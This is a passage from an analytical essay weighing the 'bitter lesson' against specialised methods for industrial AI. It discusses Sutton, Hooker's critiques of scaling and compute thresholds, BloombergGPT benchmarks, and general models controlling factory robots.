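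In chess, researchers had spent years programming human understanding of the game, but the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games they played against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Early vision programs looked for edges and other features that people had chosen. Modern networks keep only convolution, which applies the same pattern detector everywhere in an image, and a few similar assumptions.

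A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that convolution is itself a human idea about images, so researchers had shifted their ingenuity to designing the network. He has a point, which makes the lesson a matter of degree.

By this standard, most of what Hochreiter recommends follows the lesson. An xLSTM has no built-in knowledge of rivers or motors and learns everything from data. TiRex is tiny, but it uses the pre-training recipe of language models and replaces formulas that specialists used to fit by hand, much as statistical methods replaced hand-built speech systems. To overcome the lesson, a method that relies heavily on built-in human knowledge would have to stay ahead as compute grows. The best candidate in Hochreiter's work is Bilateral AI, which combines explicit rules with neural networks but has not yet shown such a result.

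Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake large language models, which he would count as another case of the bitter lesson. Many people instead take the lesson to mean that bigger language models will win. In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he granted to Patel that LLMs use massive computation, but also called them "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because they imitate what people have written. Patel asked why a system that learns from experience couldn't start from an LLM. Sutton answered that it could in principle, but that researchers who start from human knowledge have always become stuck in it.

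Patel's side of this argument has held up better so far, since the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 came from reinforcement learning on top of LLMs. But Sutton had treated mathematics as a separate case, closer to planning than to learning how the physical world behaves. A factory is a fairer test of his view, because the machine's response shows whether an action worked. If a robot that had learned purely by trial and error outperformed every LLM there, Sutton would be right and the LLM companies wrong.

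### Small models that beat larger ones

Sara Hooker, a member of the AI100 panel, attacks the belief that larger models are better in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She had given her main examples in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23, also with 8 billion, outperformed BLOOM with 176 billion. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the scores of the best models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker credits cleaner data, instruction fine-tuning, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques that need little or no extra training compute.

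The examples compare models from different years, so size is not the only difference between them. "Small" refers only to the number of parameters. The table uses the developers' token counts, the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, and the refitted Chinchilla law.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Predicted reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
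| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 0.18 |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 0.20 |

Llama 3 8B has 22 times fewer parameters than BLOOM but took almost twice as much compute to train. BLOOM was trained on only about two tokens per parameter, far too few by the Chinchilla rule, so it was easy to beat. Falcon is a better example for Hooker's argument because it used five times as much compute as Llama 3 8B, and the scaling law predicts a clearly lower loss for it. If Llama 3 8B is still as good or better, the difference must come from better data and later training, as she argues. How the two compare depends on the test, however. On MMLU, Falcon scored about 70% and the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scored 68%.

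Comparing models within one generation separates the effect of size from that of training method. Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the same amount of text, and it scored 82% on MMLU. The same pattern appears in 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's top model of two months earlier, at about 15% of the cost per task. But GPT-6.2 Astra, the more expensive model released alongside Sol, scored five points higher than either. OpenAI doesn't publish the models' sizes, so price is only a rough guide to size. The most expensive models still tend to perform best at any given time.

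Many small models also get part of their ability from large ones. In distillation, a large "teacher" model trains a small "student". The teacher can write example texts, or it can supply its probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives "leaking" 60%, "blocked" 30% and "hot" 10% after the words "the pump is", the student learns about three plausible faults from one sentence, while ordinary text would show it only one. Hooker lists distillation among the techniques that make up for a lack of size, and cites the Aya 23 paper as one of her references. Aya 23, her own example of a small model that beats a much larger one, was therefore trained with help from a larger model. If nobody trained large models, small ones would lose this source of improvement.

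Hooker's technical explanation of why scaling is wasteful also weakens the case for small models in factories. Training minimises the average error, so a network learns common patterns early and rare ones late. Extra parameters therefore go mostly into learning a small set of unusual cases. She considers this very inefficient, and it may be, but a fault detector's purpose is to find unusual cases.

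Hooker has a commercial stake in her view, as Hochreiter does in his. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* that she co-founded Adaption Labs to build cheaper models that adapt while in use. One of the company's ideas is to keep a large model unchanged and have it select from small add-on networks, each trained for one kind of task. This compromise between general and specialised models still requires the large one.

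### Chips that favour one design

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. If transformers won for this reason, industry may have more cause to look at other methods than it would if they had won on merit. Neural networks were themselves held back by hardware for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications that deep networks need. The breakthrough came from graphics chips, which engineers had designed for games and films. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to teach a network to recognise cats, and a year later another team did it with two cores and four graphics chips.

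Capsule networks may be a more recent example of a method held back by hardware. Their designers wanted to improve on convolutional networks' poor handling of rotated objects. Capsule networks run acceptably on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips that other networks use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to language models, where chips optimised for transformers may hold back text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several steps.

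Hochreiter's original LSTM had the same handicap, and his group gave up some of the LSTM's ability to track hidden states so that mLSTM could train in parallel. This is good evidence that hardware shapes which methods researchers pursue. It doesn't show that a worse method displaced a better one, and Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know how an idea would have performed on different chips.

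The argument also qualifies Sutton's, because computation has become cheaper mainly in particular forms, and methods that need those forms benefit most. Factories use different hardware from data centres. Small networks with a fixed memory suit a microcontroller better than transformers with a growing cache. This difference in hardware may be the strongest reason to expect different methods in industry.

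### BloombergGPT and its rivals

In March 2023 the financial-data company Bloomberg tested whether a language model trained for one field would do better in that field. *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a model with about 50 billion parameters, trained on 569 billion tokens, roughly half of them financial and half general. Training it took a little more than half the compute used to train GPT-3.

In the summer of 2023, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used Bloomberg's published scores to compare BloombergGPT with OpenAI's general models. The comparison also included small models, each trained by other researchers for a single task.

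| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small single-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Mood towards a named company or product | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Sorting commodity headlines | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in contracts | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Questions about financial reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks without any special training in finance. Li and colleagues suggest that its larger size may explain this. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute is about a hundred times BloombergGPT's, so the comparison is not a fair test of specialisation. Bloomberg's own comparison was fairer because it included general models of the time, such as GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM. BloombergGPT beat all three on every task in the table except finding names, where GPT-NeoX was ahead by a fraction of a point. Financial data did help at comparable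 scale, but it helped much less than a hundredfold increase in compute.

This explains how *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) can still credit BloombergGPT with proving that specialised models work better in finance. The claim is true of the general models that Bloomberg tested, but it was out of date within months.

The last column is more relevant to factories. A fine-tuned BERT, a network hundreds of times smaller than BloombergGPT, scored nine points higher than GPT-4 at sorting headlines. The best model for finding names was a conditional random field, a statistical method from before deep learning that labels each word with the help of its neighbours. It scored 83 after training on similar contracts but only 17 after training on ordinary news. Narrow models can thus be excellent and cheap as long as their inputs resemble their training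 data. BloombergGPT, the specialised model that did worse than general ones, was expensive and built like a general model but with less compute. General models have improved greatly since 2023 and may have overtaken narrow models on these tasks too, but narrow models remain far cheaper to run.

### General models in control of robots

Specialised methods should have an advantage in robotics, because text contains little about how hard to grip a bracket. In November 2026 Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics 2.5, its most capable vision-language-action model according to Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Such a model turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of bins and packed them in the order the line needed. They succeeded 96% of the time, according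 to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), but Google did not disclose the number of trials or how fast the line ran. If 96% is the rate for a single part, a container of ten would be completely right 66% of the time.

The best general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with a simulated humanoid in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). This rate is not directly comparable with the Mercedes robots' higher one, because those robots did one job, while Astra faced ten household and industrial tasks. For each task, Astra had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then had to do the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

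General models are also improving very fast. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports tests in which the robotics company XDOF had real two-armed robots attempt each of 16 tasks thirty times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 41.2% two months later. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to unfold a T-shirt, after other models had failed 143 times. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that LLMs took the first two places in an index of robot control, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

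Specialists still have advantages in dexterity and speed. In an October simulation test, described in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, general models understood instructions and space much better than robot-control models. But all four general models lost to a specialist called Paimon at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. One model recognised a pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it until the researchers told it to hold the handles. In one set of runs, GPT-6 Astra needed 32 minutes on average, even with every aid switched on. Playground also finds the leading systems slow and expensive.

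A specialised model can be faster than a general one, as Google's own range shows. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that judges when to end an action, such as pouring coffee. It performs almost as well as much larger models and runs four times as fast. Its timing is off by almost a second on average, which is accurate enough for pouring coffee but not for catching a falling part.

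Even among specialised robot models, progress has often come from more data. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of challenges for humanoids says he had expected inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to require force sensors. The company Physical Intelligence solved both tasks with cameras alone by training on more demonstrations. The result resembles Sutton's examples because researchers expected to need a special solution and more training was enough, although a force sensor isn't human knowledge in his sense.

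### General models that use or build specialists

A general model can use a specialist as a tool, so it is not always necessary to choose between them. Anthropic tested this by connecting its models to robots in several ways. The models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly, but they completed real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pre-trained controller. In the Mercedes trial, similarly, one model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, warns that LLMs leave long gaps between commands and may be less reliable than proven robot software. Both are reasons to give fast movements to a separate controller.

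A general model can also build a specialised system. Artificial Analysis let the models carry over their own code from practice to the test, so it partly measured how well they could prepare tools for themselves. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes a looser example, in which an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and after five attempts it painted a very good Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. None of these experiments shows a general model training a factory controller that then runs unsupervised for months, which is the case that matters most for Hochreiter.

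Such a division makes economic sense. Suppose a camera inspects one part a second and a remote general model charges one cent per image. A specialised model that costs $100,000 to develop and a hundredth of a cent per image to run pays for itself after about ten million parts, or four months of continuous production. If a general model can develop the same specialised model for $1,000, it pays for itself in little more than a day. Cheaper development would make specialised models worthwhile for many jobs too small to justify an engineer's time.

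Hochreiter and Sutton could then both be right. General models trained with enormous compute might design thousands of different controllers for factories, some of them recurrent networks, others simple formulas or sets of rules. Hochreiter would get his variety of methods, but as a result of scaling. Sutton wrote that he wants AI systems that can discover as people can, rather than systems that contain what people have discovered. A general model that finds a good controller by trial and error fits that description, however specialised the controller is.

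The variety might still be smaller than he expects. One general model could use the same few designs everywhere, as engineers do now. Counting the different techniques in its controllers, rather than the controllers themselves, would show whether it does.

### Forecasts and rules based on compute

If general models completely replace specialised methods, the compute used in the largest training runs remains a useful guide to what AI will be able to do in industry. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that the raw compute of the largest training systems has been growing about 3.55-fold a year, or 160-fold in four years, and forecasts a slowdown after 2028. The computing power that a dollar buys grows only about 1.39-fold a year, so if companies could no longer increase their spending, a tenfold rise in compute would take seven years instead of less than two. If this slowdown comes before general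 models are reliable enough for factories, it would delay any takeover there.

If specialised methods outperform general models, such forecasts are of little use for predicting progress in industry, which would depend more on sensor data, simulations and the time engineers need to rebuild a production line. In the mixed case, compute helps to predict when general models can design good controllers, but not when factories will install them.

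Rules that use training compute as a threshold face a similar problem. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26, and a 2025 California law uses the same number. Hooker considers fixed thresholds short-sighted. They leave out the compute a model uses to reason after training, and in her view nobody can reliably predict which abilities appear at which scale. They also fail to account for distillation. Training a student model with 8 billion parameters on two trillion tokens takes about 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the European threshold, even if training its teacher took far more than the threshold.

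Events since 2024 support her. A rule based only on the 10^26 threshold would cover Grok 4 from 2025 but miss most of the Claude models released in 2026. Better algorithms make the problem worse every year. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about two years.

Compute still has an advantage despite Hooker's critique, because developers know roughly how much a training run will use before there is a model to test. Regulators can therefore use a compute threshold to decide whom to examine first, as long as they don't treat everything below it as safe. Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that changes with each year's models and combine it with measures of ability. This would work better for larger models than for efficient ones, since a strong model trained with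 little compute would still fall below the threshold and be missed unless the ability tests caught it.

Training-compute thresholds do not suit the small controllers inside machines. A network with a million parameters can run a press that injures someone, but training it takes far too little compute to draw a regulator's attention. If general models begin to design such controllers in large numbers, a compute threshold may cover those models, but each controller will still need evidence that it is safe for its job.
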